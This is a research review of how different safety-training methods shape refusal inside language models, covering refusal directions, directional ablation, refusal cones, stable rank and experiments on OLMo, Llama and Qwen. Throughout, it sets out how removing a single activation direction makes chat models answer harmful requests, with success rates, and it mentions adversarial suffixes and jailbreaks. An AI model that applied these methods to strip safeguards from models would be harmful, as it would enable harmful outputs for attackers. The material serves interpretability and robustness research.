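# How different safety training methods change refusal inside language models

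## How refusal is found inside a model, and what would count as a difference

Developers first train a large language model on an enormous body of text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). After this stage, called pretraining, the model will continue almost any prompt in a plausible way. In post-training, developers train the model further on example answers, comparisons between answers, or rewards, until it follows instructions, holds a conversation and turns down requests for help with serious harm. Turning down a request is called refusal, and a familiar example is "I cannot help with that."

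In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) found that a single direction in the internal activations controls refusal in each of thirteen chat models. Removing that direction makes a model answer harmful requests, and adding it makes the model refuse harmless ones. Those models had learned to refuse by conventional methods, from example answers and preference comparisons. Developers now have other methods, including adversarial training and training on written reasoning about rules, and a model trained with one of these might represent refusal differently. Testing this requires a way to locate refusal inside a model and an agreed definition of what counts as a difference.

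### Activations, directions and two operations on them

Chat models are almost all transformers, networks built from a stack of similar layers. For every token the model keeps a long vector of numbers, the residual stream, which each layer reads and adds to. Write $x_i^{(l)}$ for the vector at token $i$ on entry to layer $l$. The layer then does two things:

$$\tilde{x}_i^{(l)} = x_i^{(l)} + \text{Attn}^{(l)}(x_{1:i}^{(l)}), \qquad x_i^{(l+1)} = \tilde{x}_i^{(l)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}(\tilde{x}_i^{(l)})$$

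The attention part brings in information from the current token and those before it. The MLP part, a small network, transforms the vector at the current token alone. Since both parts only add to the vector, whatever an early layer adds stays available to later layers unless something cancels it. After the last layer, the model turns the vector into probabilities for the next token.

A direction in this space is a vector of length one, and an activation's component along it is the dot product of the two. Much research on model internals relies on the hypothesis that models represent concepts as directions, so that an activation's component along a concept's direction is large when the concept is present and small when it is absent.

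The standard way to look for a refusal direction is the difference in means. A researcher runs the model on a set of harmful prompts and a set of harmless ones, records the activations at one layer and one token position, and subtracts one average from the other:

$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}, \qquad \hat{r} = r / \lVert r \rVert$$

Suppose the residual stream had only two coordinates. Two harmful prompts give the activations (4, 5) and (6, 3), which average to (5, 4). Two harmless prompts give (1, 1) and (3, −1), which average to (2, 0). The difference in means is (3, 4). Its length is 5, so the unit vector $\hat{r}$ is (0.6, 0.8).

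Directional ablation subtracts from an activation its component along the chosen direction:

$$x' = x - \hat{r}\,(\hat{r}^{\top} x)$$

For the harmful activation (6, 3), the component is 0.6 × 6 + 0.8 × 3 = 6. Subtracting 6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.6, 4.8) leaves (2.4, −1.8), which has no component along $\hat{r}$. The harmless activation (3, −1) has a component of 1, and ablation takes it to (2.4, −1.8) as well, so the two prompts become indistinguishable in this toy model. Real activations have thousands of coordinates, and two prompts that agree along one direction still differ along many others. However, the two averages used to estimate $\hat{r}$ still coincide after ablation, as they do in the toy model.

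Activation addition does the reverse. Adding $r$ to the harmless activation (1, 1) gives (4, 5), the same activation as one of the harmful prompts.

### The result in thirteen chat models

Arditi and colleagues studied models whose parameters anyone can download, ranging from 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. Qwen and Yi were safety-trained by fine-tuning, and the other three by preference optimisation. For each model, they took 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and computed a difference in means at every layer and at several token positions near the end of the prompt. They compared these candidates on held-out prompts and kept the one that best stopped refusal when removed and caused it when added, while otherwise changing the model least.

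The removal test used 100 harmful instructions from JailbreakBench. Each answer was scored twice, once by searching for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry" and once by a separate classifier model that judges whether an answer is unsafe. The unmodified models refused nearly every instruction. With the direction ablated at every layer and token, every model refused less often and gave unsafe answers. In the addition test, which used 100 harmless instructions, the models began to refuse. When asked for three physical benefits of yoga, Gemma 7B replied that information about yoga could be dangerous.

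Removing the refusal direction did little other damage. Llama 3 70B scored 79.8% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, compared with 79.9% before. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, fell in every model family; Llama 3 70B dropped from 61.8% to 59.5%. Arditi and colleagues link this decline to how close the test's questions come to topics that models refuse.

A comparison between training methods has to hold fixed conditions such as the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions at the head of a conversation), because they can change how resistant a model appears. Harmful compliance after ablation is the share of harmful requests that a model answers harmfully once a direction has been removed, so a lower figure means a more resistant model. On the HarmBench benchmark, this figure for Qwen 7B was 79.2% with its default system prompt and 74.8% without it. For Llama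 2 7B it was 22.6% with the system prompt and 79.9% without, and for Llama 2 70B it was 4.4% and 62.9%. Someone who saw only the results with the system prompt would have concluded that Meta's training had produced more resistant models.

The experiment is causal, so it provides stronger evidence than a correlation between activations and refusals. Still, Arditi and colleagues describe it as an existence proof that each of these models has a direction whose removal disables refusal. They chose the best direction from many candidates, so the result does not show how typical that direction is or whether others would work as well. They also warn that larger or proprietary models may differ, and that "refusal direction" is only a functional name, since the vector might represent harm, danger, or something with no simple description. The method creates this ambiguity because its two sets of prompts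 differ both in whether the request is harmful and in whether the model refuses, as the models refuse nearly all the harmful requests.

### Harmfulness and refusal come apart

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, used a model's mistakes to distinguish how it represents harmfulness from how it represents refusal. They collected harmful prompts that the model accepts and harmless ones that it refuses, along with prompts that it handles correctly. They then compared the model's activations at the last token of the user's instruction and at the last token of the whole input, which comes after the formatting markers that close the user's turn. Accepted harmful prompts had activations similar to those of other harmful prompts at the end of the instruction, but similar to those of other accepted prompts at the end of the input. So the earlier position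 reflects whether the request is harmful, and the later one reflects whether the model is about to refuse.

Each position yields a direction, one for harmfulness and one for refusal, and adding either one makes Qwen2, Llama 2 and Llama 3 models refuse harmless requests. To tell the two apart, Zhao and colleagues followed each instruction with a question asking whether the prompt could cause harm, which the model was to answer with "Certainly" or "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to a harmless instruction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left it at "No".

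A reader of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* objected on the forum LessWrong that a model which answers "No" has not declined to answer, even though "No" is a word that expresses refusal. The authors conceded much of this, replying that the refusal direction may work at a shallow level, by bringing out tokens that express refusal, and that it remains unsettled whether models have any higher-level concept of declining. The harmfulness and refusal directions still appear to be separate, since they push the same answer in opposite ways. But the objection weakens the idea that the refusal direction is where a model "decides" in any rich sense.

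The distinction between recognising harm and refusing is important when comparing training methods. Zhao and colleagues report that fine-tuning a model to accept harmful instructions barely changed its internal representation of their harmfulness. Training can evidently break or strengthen the link between recognition and refusal with little change to the recognition itself, and a difference in means taken at one position may capture either of the two.

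### More directions than one

Difference in means always returns a single vector, so it cannot show that a model has only one refusal direction. In *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) instead kept the model frozen and used gradient descent to train the direction itself. They trained it so that the model would answer harmful requests when the direction was removed, refuse harmless ones when it was added, and otherwise behave as before on harmless prompts. On Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models, removing this optimised direction suppressed refusal as well as removing the difference-in-means direction did, with fewer side effects. Qwen 2.5 14B, for example, scores 70.8% on TruthfulQA when unmodified, 63.3% with the difference-in-means direction removed and 67.9% with the optimised direction removed.

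They then looked for whole regions of working directions. A cone is the set of all combinations of some perpendicular basis vectors with weights that are never negative:

$$R_N = \Big\{ \sum_{i=1}^{N} \lambda_i b_i \;:\; \lambda_i \ge 0 \Big\} \setminus \{0\}$$

In the two-coordinate example, with basis vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), the cone is the upper right quarter of the plane, and (0.6, 0.8) is one of infinitely many directions inside it. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones of up to five dimensions in every model they tested, and checked each cone by sampling 256 directions from it. The weakest sampled directions got weaker as dimensions were added. This decline was slower in larger models, perhaps because they have more coordinates. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 has 5,120, while the 1.5-billion-parameter version has 1,536.

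Removing any one direction in a five-dimensional refusal cone already stops much of the refusal, so it isn't necessary to remove all five dimensions. To test whether the directions act through separate mechanisms, Wollschläger and colleagues first tried perpendicularity, but found it too weak a test. When they removed one of two perpendicular refusal directions, the other also faded in later layers, because the network's non-linear steps had linked them. Their stricter criterion, representational independence, requires that removing either direction leave the activations' alignment with the other unchanged at every layer. Several refusal directions met it. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them together stopped more refusals, and removing four stopped more than removing the difference-in-means direction alone, which suggests some redundancy. However, the researchers optimised all the directions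 towards the same target answers, which they had generated with the help of the difference-in-means direction, so the search was less independent of the older method than it appears.

*The Hidden Dimensions of LLM Alignment* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar result by a different method. The researchers gave Llama 3.1 8B extra safety training against jailbreaks (prompts designed to get round refusal), fitted a linear map to the resulting shift in activations, and split it into perpendicular components. The largest component predicted whether the model would refuse, and removing it abolished the trained model's refusals. Smaller components responded to features of particular jailbreaks, such as a hypothetical framing or a role for the model to play. Removing one of these stopped the model from refusing a family of jailbreaks that set requests in an imagined scenario, but it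 still refused the other kinds. Because the method measures only what changed, it may miss anything the model already had before the extra training, including the ability to recognise toxic content.

Models also refuse requests for reasons other than harm, such as when a request is incomplete, needs abilities the model lacks, or treats it as human. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction*, computed a direction for each of eleven kinds of refusal. On Gemma 2 9B, the cosine similarity between them (1 for the same direction, 0 for perpendicular ones) was typically 0.4 to 0.6, with the safety kinds grouped together. Yet adding any of the eleven directions had nearly the same effect, increasing both refusal of harmful prompts and over-refusal (the refusal of harmless requests). The manner of refusal varied, with some directions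 producing moral judgements and others producing brief statements that the model did not understand.

Removing directions distinguished the kinds of refusal more clearly. On a common pool of prompts, directions computed from a single kind mostly transferred badly. Removing the general safety direction turned 12.5% of refusals into answers on Qwen 7B, 14.1% on Llama 3 8B and 1.8% on Gemma. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all eleven kinds raised those figures to 87.1%, 69.5% and 81.1%. Joad and colleagues also write that removing the safety direction makes safety-style refusals collapse but leaves refusal rates of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 on the other kinds, which is hard to reconcile with the 1.8% on Gemma. The result for the mixed direction is firmer. It suggests that the kinds of refusal share a common core, and it shows how much an estimated direction depends on the prompts used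 to compute it.

### Four ways in which two models can differ

With these corrections in hand, "refusal works differently in this model" can mean at least four things, and they have different consequences for safety.

Two models may have refusal directions that point different ways. If one toy model's refusal direction is (0.6, 0.8) and another's is (0.8, −0.6), their cosine similarity is zero. Removing the first model's direction from the second doesn't affect the second model's refusals, but removing the second model's own direction ends them. A low cosine similarity is therefore not evidence that refusal is harder to remove. It is also hard to interpret unless both models were trained from the same pretrained model, because separate pretraining runs need not give a concept the same coordinates.

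Refusal may occupy more dimensions in one model than in another. Researchers can measure this by the largest cone of directions that control refusal, or by the stable rank of a matrix, which is near 1 when one direction dominates it. The number of dimensions alone is a poor guide to how hard refusal is to remove. Extra dimensions give an attacker more targets if refusal needs all of them, but the attacker has to remove them all if any one is enough. Researchers can tell these cases apart only by joint ablation, which removes several dimensions at once.

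Training methods may also differ in which layers or components write the refusal direction. In Qwen 1.8B, Arditi and colleagues identified eight attention heads (units within the attention part of a layer) that wrote most strongly to this direction. An adversarial suffix, a string of text optimised to defeat refusal, shifted those heads' attention from the harmful instruction to the suffix itself. A different training method could leave the direction unchanged but have other heads or a later layer write it. The suffix might then stop working, while ablating the direction would work as before.

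Part of refusal may lie outside any linear direction. For example, suppose harmful prompts have activations at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and harmless ones at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). The rule "refuse when both coordinates have the same sign" separates them perfectly, but both averages are (0, 0), so the difference in means is zero and gives no direction. In models that write out their reasoning before answering, the decision to refuse may also depend partly on that text.

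These can occur together, and a single ablation score cannot say which of them is at work.

### When no direction turns up

In that last example, refusal is fragile, but the estimate fails to find a refusal direction, so an analyst might call the model robust. Ablating the first coordinate sends one harmful and one harmless prompt to (0, 1) and the other two to (0, −1), so the rule can no longer separate harmful prompts from harmless ones.

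Wollschläger and colleagues found that for many models, especially in the Qwen 2.5 family, most difference-in-means candidates had side effects too large for them to count as working directions. The best candidate, found by searching over layers and token positions, still stopped refusal about as well as an optimised direction did. But an analyst who tried only one layer and one position could easily have picked a candidate that failed and wrongly concluded that refusal in Qwen 2.5 is hard to disable.

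A harder case to read comes from Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*. They trained Llama 3 8B on three unrelated tasks in turn, mixing in the same 500 safety examples each time, and varied only what the model was to learn from those examples. In one version it learned to reproduce written refusals and helpful answers. In the other it learned to match the original model's output scores. Both versions ended up refusing nearly all of sixty held-out harmful prompts. The researchers then estimated each version's own refusal direction and measured the fraction of refusals that ablation removed:

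$$\Delta = 1 - \frac{\text{refusal rate after ablation}}{\text{refusal rate before}}$$

It removed 71% of refusals from the version that matched the original's scores, close to the original model's 69%, but 6% from the version trained on written refusals. Both versions were trained on the same examples, so the training signal alone made the difference. On Mistral 7B the gap was smaller, 32% against 19%.

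The 6% result may not mean that refusal became robust. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used the same layer and token position throughout, and refusal may have moved to another layer or spread over several directions. The estimate of the refusal direction may also have become less accurate. Its harmless prompts came from XSTest, a set of safe prompts that look risky, and this version refused about a quarter of them, against under 5% for the other. Including refused prompts in the harmless average weakens a contrast meant to isolate refusal. Testing an optimised direction at several layers would help to choose between these explanations.

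The opposite error is to count any loss of refusal as success. On GPT-OSS-20B, an open model that reasons in writing, *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports that a direction taken at the end of the prompt undid 4% of refusals. Another direction, averaged over the written reasoning, removed 88%, but only by making the output incoherent. A finding that a model resists such interventions depends on which ones were tried, so a wider search makes it stronger evidence.

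### A fresh estimate for each model, and a baseline

Training can change the refusal direction, so an estimate made before training may be inaccurate afterwards. In *Anchoring Refusal Direction*, Du, Fan and colleagues (2025) tracked the direction while fine-tuning Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2 models on reasoning problems and general dialogue. The direction drifted in all three, most sharply during the first pass through the data, and it always drifted strongly in the layers near the output.

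If training changes a model's refusal direction, ablating the old direction removes only part of the new one. When the two have cosine similarity $c$, ablating the old direction from an activation that lies along the new one leaves a fraction $1 - c^2$ of it in place. On Mistral, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado measured a cosine to the original direction of 0.976 after training on the original's scores and 0.718 after training on written refusals, which would leave about 5% and 48% respectively. Someone who reused the original direction could mistake that 48% for resistance to ablation.

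Du and colleagues consider drift one reason that models lose safety during fine-tuning, and a penalty that limited drift preserved more of that safety. But the Mistral figures are evidence against drift as a general measure of safety. The version whose direction had turned further answered 1.0% of HarmBench's harmful requests, while the version that had kept its direction answered 46.7%, not far below the original's 52.1%.

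Models trained by the same method can still differ in which jailbreaks work on them. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) built 150 small models from 25 pretraining datasets, with three pretraining runs per dataset and two runs of identical safety training on each result. For every pair of models, they correlated how often each jailbreak prompt got past refusal. The correlation was 0.984 between two safety-training runs on one pretrained model, 0.811 between models pretrained separately on the same data, and 0.779 between models pretrained on different data. These results measure behaviour and don't show how much internal directions vary, but they make it risky to attribute a difference between a Llama and a Qwen model, for example, to how each was trained to refuse. It is safer to compare models that start from one pretrained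 model and differ only in post-training. Even then, one run per method is weak evidence, because Chang and colleagues attribute 19% of the variation in their models' overall failure rates to the random order of the post-training examples.

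## Ordinary refusal training and why it concentrates refusal

Most chat models learn to refuse in two steps. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, developers pair harmful requests with written refusals, mix these pairs into a much larger set of ordinary requests with helpful answers, and train the model to reproduce the answers token by token. For a request $q$ and a refusal $y$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}} = -\sum_t \log \pi(y_t \mid q, y_{<t})$$

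where $\pi$ is the probability that the model gives to each token of the refusal, given the request and the tokens before it. Training lowers the loss by raising those probabilities.

In the second step, preference training, each request comes with a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected answer $y^-$. For a harmful request, the preferred answer is usually a refusal. The older form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a separate model to predict which answers people prefer and then reward the chat model for high predicted scores. Many developers now use direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model:

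$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\Big(\beta\Big[\log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid q)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid q)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid q)}\Big]\Big)$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from the end of supervised training, $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how far the model can move from the frozen copy. The term in square brackets starts at zero. If training makes the preferred answer twice as likely as before and the rejected answer half as likely, the term rises to log 2 − log ½ = log 4, and the loss falls.

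### Stock openings

Models trained this way begin most of their refusals with the same few words. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave 330 harmful instructions to two chat models. Meta's Llama 2 7B began 96.1% of its answers with "I cannot" or "I apologize", and Google's Gemma 7B began 96.7% with "I am unable". Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoding One Safety Trigger Token for Balancing Safety and Usability*, gave 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B. Every refusal began with the token "I", and 96% began with "I cannot fulfill".

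Gu and colleagues trace this uniformity to both steps of training. People who write example refusals tend to reuse a few templates. In preference training, a refusal earns a high reward whatever the harmful request was, so a model can earn that reward by opening every refusal the same way.

Training also puts little pressure on a model to change anything beyond the opening of its answers. Qi and colleagues took pretrained models with no safety training and made their answers begin with "I apologize, but I cannot". The share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% for Llama 2 7B and from 85.4% to 1.0% for Gemma 7B. The models had evidently learned how to continue a refusal during pretraining, so safety training could succeed by supplying the start. Qi and colleagues also compared the chat models with their pretrained versions at each token of a harmful answer, and found that their predictions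 differed most over the first few tokens. They point out that human writers rarely produce examples that begin to comply and then refuse. During reinforcement learning, a model that already opens with a refusal almost never begins a harmful answer, so it receives no penalty that would teach it to recover from one.

Developers who have never shared a model can therefore train on nearly the same first token of refusals. This could explain why Arditi and colleagues found a refusal direction in all thirteen of their models, but only if uniform wording leads to uniform activations.

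### From a repeated token to a shared direction

Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, proposes a mechanism for that link and tests it on OLMo-2 1B, a small open model with 16 layers and 2,048 coordinates in its residual stream. The argument starts in the last layer, at the position from which the model predicts the first token of its answer. Call the activation there $x_i$ for the $i$-th training example. Each token $k$ in the vocabulary has an output vector $w_k$. The model scores a token by the dot product of $w_k$ and $x_i$ (plus a constant), and converts the scores into probabilities $p_{i,k}$. If the training refusal begins with token $k_i$, the gradient of the first-token loss with respect to the activation is

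$$g_i = \sum_k p_{i,k}\, w_k - w_{k_i}$$

Gradient descent moves along $-g_i$, towards $w_{k_i}$, the output vector of the refusal's first token, and away from a weighted average of the output vectors of the tokens the model currently expects. If every refusal begins with "I", $w_{k_i}$ is the same vector in every gradient.

A toy vocabulary shows how refusals with the same opening push activations in similar directions. Let "I", "Sure" and "Sorry" have the output vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). For one harmful request, the model gives them probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3, so their weighted average is (0.1, 0.3). Training on a refusal that begins with "I" pushes the activation along (0.9, −0.3), which is the vector for "I" minus that average. For another request, the probabilities are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3, and the same opening pushes along (0.8, −0.2). The two pushes have a cosine similarity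 of 0.997. If the second refusal began with "Sorry" instead, its push would be (−0.2, −1.2), and the similarity would be only 0.16.

Training changes the activations by adjusting the model's parameters. The change in an activation therefore depends on how it responds to each parameter, and need not point along $-g_i$. To measure this change, Labunets took one very small training step on a single example, recorded how the activations moved at each layer, and restored the parameters before the next example.

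### Stable rank

To measure how far a set of vectors concentrates along one direction, stack them as the rows of a matrix $M$. Its stable rank is

$$\text{sr}(M) = \frac{\lVert M \rVert_F^2}{\lVert M \rVert_2^2}$$

The stable rank of a matrix is its squared Frobenius norm divided by the square of its largest singular value. The numerator is the sum of the squares of all the entries, and the denominator is the part of that sum lying along the strongest direction. The stable rank is 1 if all the rows are parallel and 4 if they spread equally over four perpendicular directions.

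Labunets proves a simple result about the first tokens of the training refusals. Let $E$ have one row for each of $N$ refusals and one column for each token in the vocabulary, with a single 1 in each row to mark that refusal's first token. Let $c_k$ be the number of refusals that begin with token $k$. Since no row has a 1 in two columns, any two different columns have a dot product of zero, and the dot product of column $k$ with itself is $c_k$. The matrix $E^\top E$ is therefore diagonal with entries $c_k$, and the singular values of $E$ are the square roots of these counts. The squared Frobenius norm is the number of ones, which is $N$. Hence

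$$\text{sr}(E) = \frac{N}{\max_k c_k} = \frac{1}{\max_k f_k}$$

where $f_k = c_k/N$ is the frequency of token $k$.

If all 80 refusals in a set begin with "I", the largest frequency is 1 and so is the stable rank. If four openings are equally common, each appears 20 times and the stable rank is 80/20 = 4. Rare openings raise the stable rank much less. If one opening appears 65 times and three others appear 5 times each, the stable rank is only 80/65, or about 1.2. The refusals that Gu and colleagues collected from Llama 2 7B have a stable rank of exactly 1, because "I cannot" and "I apologize" share a first token.

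This result concerns the training targets. The gradients also depend on the model's predictions and output vectors, which may blur the differences between openings, and they then have to pass back through the network to the middle layers, where refusal directions have most effect. For an idealised layer that acts on every example through the same invertible matrix $B$, Labunets proves that

$$\frac{\text{sr}(A)}{\kappa(B)^2} \le \text{sr}(AB) \le \kappa(B)^2\, \text{sr}(A)$$

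where $A$ holds the gradients and $\kappa(B)$, the condition number, is the ratio of the most that $B$ stretches any vector to the least. With a condition number of 2, the stable rank can change by at most a factor of four. Real layers act differently on different prompts, and the bounds multiply over many layers until they guarantee very little, so the question has to be settled by measurement.

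Labunets took 80 harmful prompts that OLMo refuses with an answer beginning "I", paired them with refusals from pools of 1 to 16 different openings, and kept the model's parameters frozen. Using more openings raised the stable rank of the gradients in every layer from layer 7 to layer 15, though the increase soon levelled off in the last layer. The stable rank at layer 7 was on average 2.3 times its value at layer 15. In a related test that measured changes in activations, the ratio was about 0.8, so the value was slightly lower at layer 7. Varied openings do seem to affect the middle layers, but measuring only gradients overstates the effect.

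### The refusal direction in OLMo

Labunets next compared these training-induced changes with the refusal direction. Subtracting the average harmless activation from each harmful one gives a matrix with one row per harmful prompt, and the average of its rows is the usual difference in means. On seven sets of 60 prompts, this matrix had a stable rank of about 1 to 3. The activation changes caused by training steps on refusals had a stable rank in the same range.

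The stable rank is close to 1 when the harmful and harmless averages lie far apart compared with the spread among harmful prompts, because every row then points roughly the same way. This could happen at a layer that separates prompts by subject and plays no part in refusal, so Labunets warns that stable rank does not measure how strongly a direction controls behaviour.

In the middle layers, a training step on one of OLMo's own refusals moved activations along the refusal direction. A step on a harmful answer obtained after ablation, or on random English words, moved them the opposite way. The match with the refusal direction was clearer in this average movement than in the variation around it. In the last layer, that variation overlapped with the variation among harmful prompts more for refusal steps than for the other two kinds of step. At layer 7, the overlap depended more on the prompts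 than on the kind of answer.

However, Labunets took these steps from the finished model, which already had a refusal direction. Raising the probability of a refusal in such a model would probably shift activations along that direction regardless of how the direction arose, so the results fit the proposed origin but don't rule out others.

OLMo's developers have released a copy of the model from each stage of training, so researchers can see when the refusal direction appears. Labunets estimated a direction for each copy from 60 harmful prompts. The pretrained model rarely refused, and ablating its direction made almost no difference. The copy from the end of supervised training refused nearly every prompt, and ablating its direction reduced refusal. Three more copies came from after DPO, after reinforcement learning with rewards that a program can check, and from the end of post-training.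 Their directions closely matched each other and the one from supervised training.

Ablation removed far fewer refusals from the supervised copy than from the later ones, although the copies had similar stable ranks, so something other than stable rank must explain the difference. This comparison can't isolate the cause because the stages differ in data and number of training steps as well as objectives.

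### Training with more openings

If repeated openings make refusal fragile, varied openings should make it harder to remove. Labunets first tested this without training, using sets of 80 harmful prompts. The reference refusals for each set, taken from a public dataset, began in 1 to 16 different ways. Sets with more openings had a higher stable rank, and ablation produced fewer harmful answers on them, but it removed only slightly fewer refusals. Part of the result may come from a wider mix of requests, because the prompts also changed from set to set and OLMo's own openings varied much less than the dataset's.

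A second experiment avoided that problem by holding the prompts fixed. Labunets fine-tuned separate copies of OLMo to refuse the same 40 harmless chemistry questions, using 1, 4, 8, 12 or 16 different refusal openings in nearly equal numbers. By the lemma, the stable ranks of the targets were 1, 4, 8, 10 and about 13.3. The last two are lower than the number of openings because 40 does not divide evenly by 12 or 16, so some openings appear more often than others. A model that refuses more has more refusals to lose, so Labunets compared the copies at the first checkpoint where each refused at least 60% of the questions.

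At these matched points, copies trained on more openings had activations with a higher stable rank, and ablation removed fewer of their refusals. The largest drop in refusal rate that ablation caused at any point in training was 55 percentage points with 8 openings and 37.5 points with 16, a difference of seven refusals on 40 questions. The vulnerability to ablation was also short-lived, peaking when refusal first became common and declining as training continued.

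This is the most direct evidence that the wording of refusals affects how a model represents them in its activations, but it comes from one small model, and the training was very unlike a developer's. Each step used a single example, whereas a real batch would contain mostly unrelated requests. The model had also learned to refuse before the experiment began. Varied openings might simply have made the chemistry refusals rely less on its existing refusal direction, which would be little evidence of what happens when a model first learns to refuse.

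The test of resistance was also narrow, because Labunets removed only one direction at a time, estimated it from the same prompts used to test it, and left removing several at once to future work. It is therefore unknown whether varied openings also protect against removing several directions together, and Labunets describes them as unlikely to be a complete defence.

It is also unclear how long models will keep using stock openings. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), a study of how models phrase refusals, reports that recent frontier models apologise and express regret much less than earlier ones. This change doesn't necessarily raise the stable rank, because "I can't help with that" begins with the same token as "I'm sorry". The first token would probably vary more if the reasons came before the refusal, which is one of the arrangements tested in *Refuse without Refusal* (2026).

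### Three objectives in an artificial language

In *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024) compared supervised training, DPO and unlearning. Their version of unlearning trains the model to make the refusal more likely and the harmful answer less likely. They trained a small transformer on an artificial language in which each input combines an operation with what it applies to. Whether an input is unsafe depends on the combination, just as "design" is harmless with "bicycle" and dangerous with "bomb". For unsafe inputs, the model learned to output a single "null" token, which represented a refusal.

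All three objectives separated the activations of safe and unsafe inputs into two clusters, with a wider gap after DPO and unlearning than after supervised training. To find the cause, Jain and colleagues subtracted the weights before safety training from those after it, mainly in MLP layers near the output. This difference strongly affected unsafe inputs but barely affected safe ones. Its outputs lay mostly in directions that the original weights could not produce, so the activations of unsafe inputs gained a component that those of safe inputs lacked. Successful jailbreaks had activations close to those of safe inputs, so the weight change had little effect on them.

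After safety training, one direction held about 62% of the variance in activations among unsafe inputs, while the strongest direction among safe inputs held 12%. These shares correspond to stable ranks of about 1.6 for unsafe inputs and 8.3 for safe ones, where stable rank is the total variance divided by the variance along the strongest direction. Each group's average is subtracted before this calculation, so the distance between the two averages cannot produce these values, though it could produce the low values in OLMo.

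Labunets's lemma may explain the concentration. Jain and colleagues represented every refusal with one null token, so the targets have a stable rank of 1. They did this to imitate the low variety of real refusals, but it means that their experiment can't show whether the dominant direction would survive more varied ones. They found similar clusters in Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B, but in those models they could only compare the pretrained versions with Meta's chat versions. The evidence that the three objectives differ mainly in degree therefore comes from the artificial language.

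### What changes from the pretrained model

Training might also have altered activations so thoroughly that no direction from the pretrained model would still work. In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) checked this by comparing refusal with truthfulness. They used the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B, a version with supervised fine-tuning on the public Tulu 3 dataset, and Meta's own chat version. For each model, they computed one direction from true and false statements and another from harmful and harmless requests.

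The truthfulness directions were very similar in all three models. A classifier fitted to the pretrained model's activations classified statements about cities as true or false with 95.9% accuracy on the chat version, compared with 94.7% for a classifier fitted to the chat version itself. But the pretrained model's refusal direction had very low cosine similarity to those of the other two models. The change was therefore specific to refusal and did not come from a general change in the models' activation coordinates.

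Du and colleagues then ablated each direction and measured how many of 100 harmful requests still drew an answer that began with a refusal phrase:

| Model | No ablation | Own direction removed | Supervised version's direction removed | Pretrained model's direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 21% | 17% | not reported | 17% |
| Supervised version | 99% | 79% | 79% | 99% |
| Meta's chat version | 98% | 1% | 36% | 95% |

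Since the pretrained model seldom refuses, its difference in means may reflect harmful subject matter more than refusal. If so, post-training is better described as creating a refusal direction than as changing one. As in OLMo, supervised training left refusals that were hard to ablate. But the last two rows come from separate training programmes, so they don't show that later stages made Meta's model more fragile.

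The 36% in the bottom row is good evidence that the supervised version and Meta's chat version share internals for refusal. The two came from the same pretrained model but learned to refuse separately, and a direction taken from one removed well over half of the other's refusals. Adding that direction to Meta's model also made it refuse 98% of harmless requests.

Two models that behave alike after supervised training can still respond differently to the next stage. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) made six copies of an early OLMo-2 1B and varied only the last 500 million tokens of pretraining. After identical supervised training, the copies scored within about one point of each other on refusal, instruction following and general ability. All six then received the same DPO training on general preference data, which weakened refusal. Across three tests of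 harmful requests, refusal fell by 32.2 percentage points in the copy trained last on ordinary web text, and by 24.0 in the copy trained last on safety text, which consisted of harmful scenarios with unsafe drafts and critiques of them.

The effect almost vanished when Lu and colleagues made the same change to a copy already trained on about four trillion tokens, so it may matter little for fully pretrained models. They measured refusals, not directions. Even so, their result gives reason not to assume that two models work alike inside just because they share a training recipe and behave alike at one stage.

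### The same order of parts in different places

Models from separate pretraining runs have no common coordinates, but their components may still be arranged in the same way. Frank (*How Alignment Routes*, 2026) looked for the attention heads that connect recognizing sensitive content to refusing, using harmful requests and political questions that Chinese models often censor. Frank paired each sensitive prompt with a control prompt that had the same structure but an acceptable subject, then swapped the activation of one head at a time between the two and measured how this changed the probability of the answer the model gave to the control.

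In Qwen3-8B, Phi-4-mini and Gemma 2 2B, the search found a "gate" head in an intermediate layer (layer 17 in Qwen and layer 13 in the other two) and later "amplifier" heads that strengthen the push towards refusal. Switching off the gate weakened the contribution of five of the six later heads tested in Qwen, three of five in Phi and two of three in Gemma. Some dependence of this kind is likely in any transformer, since later heads use the output of earlier layers.

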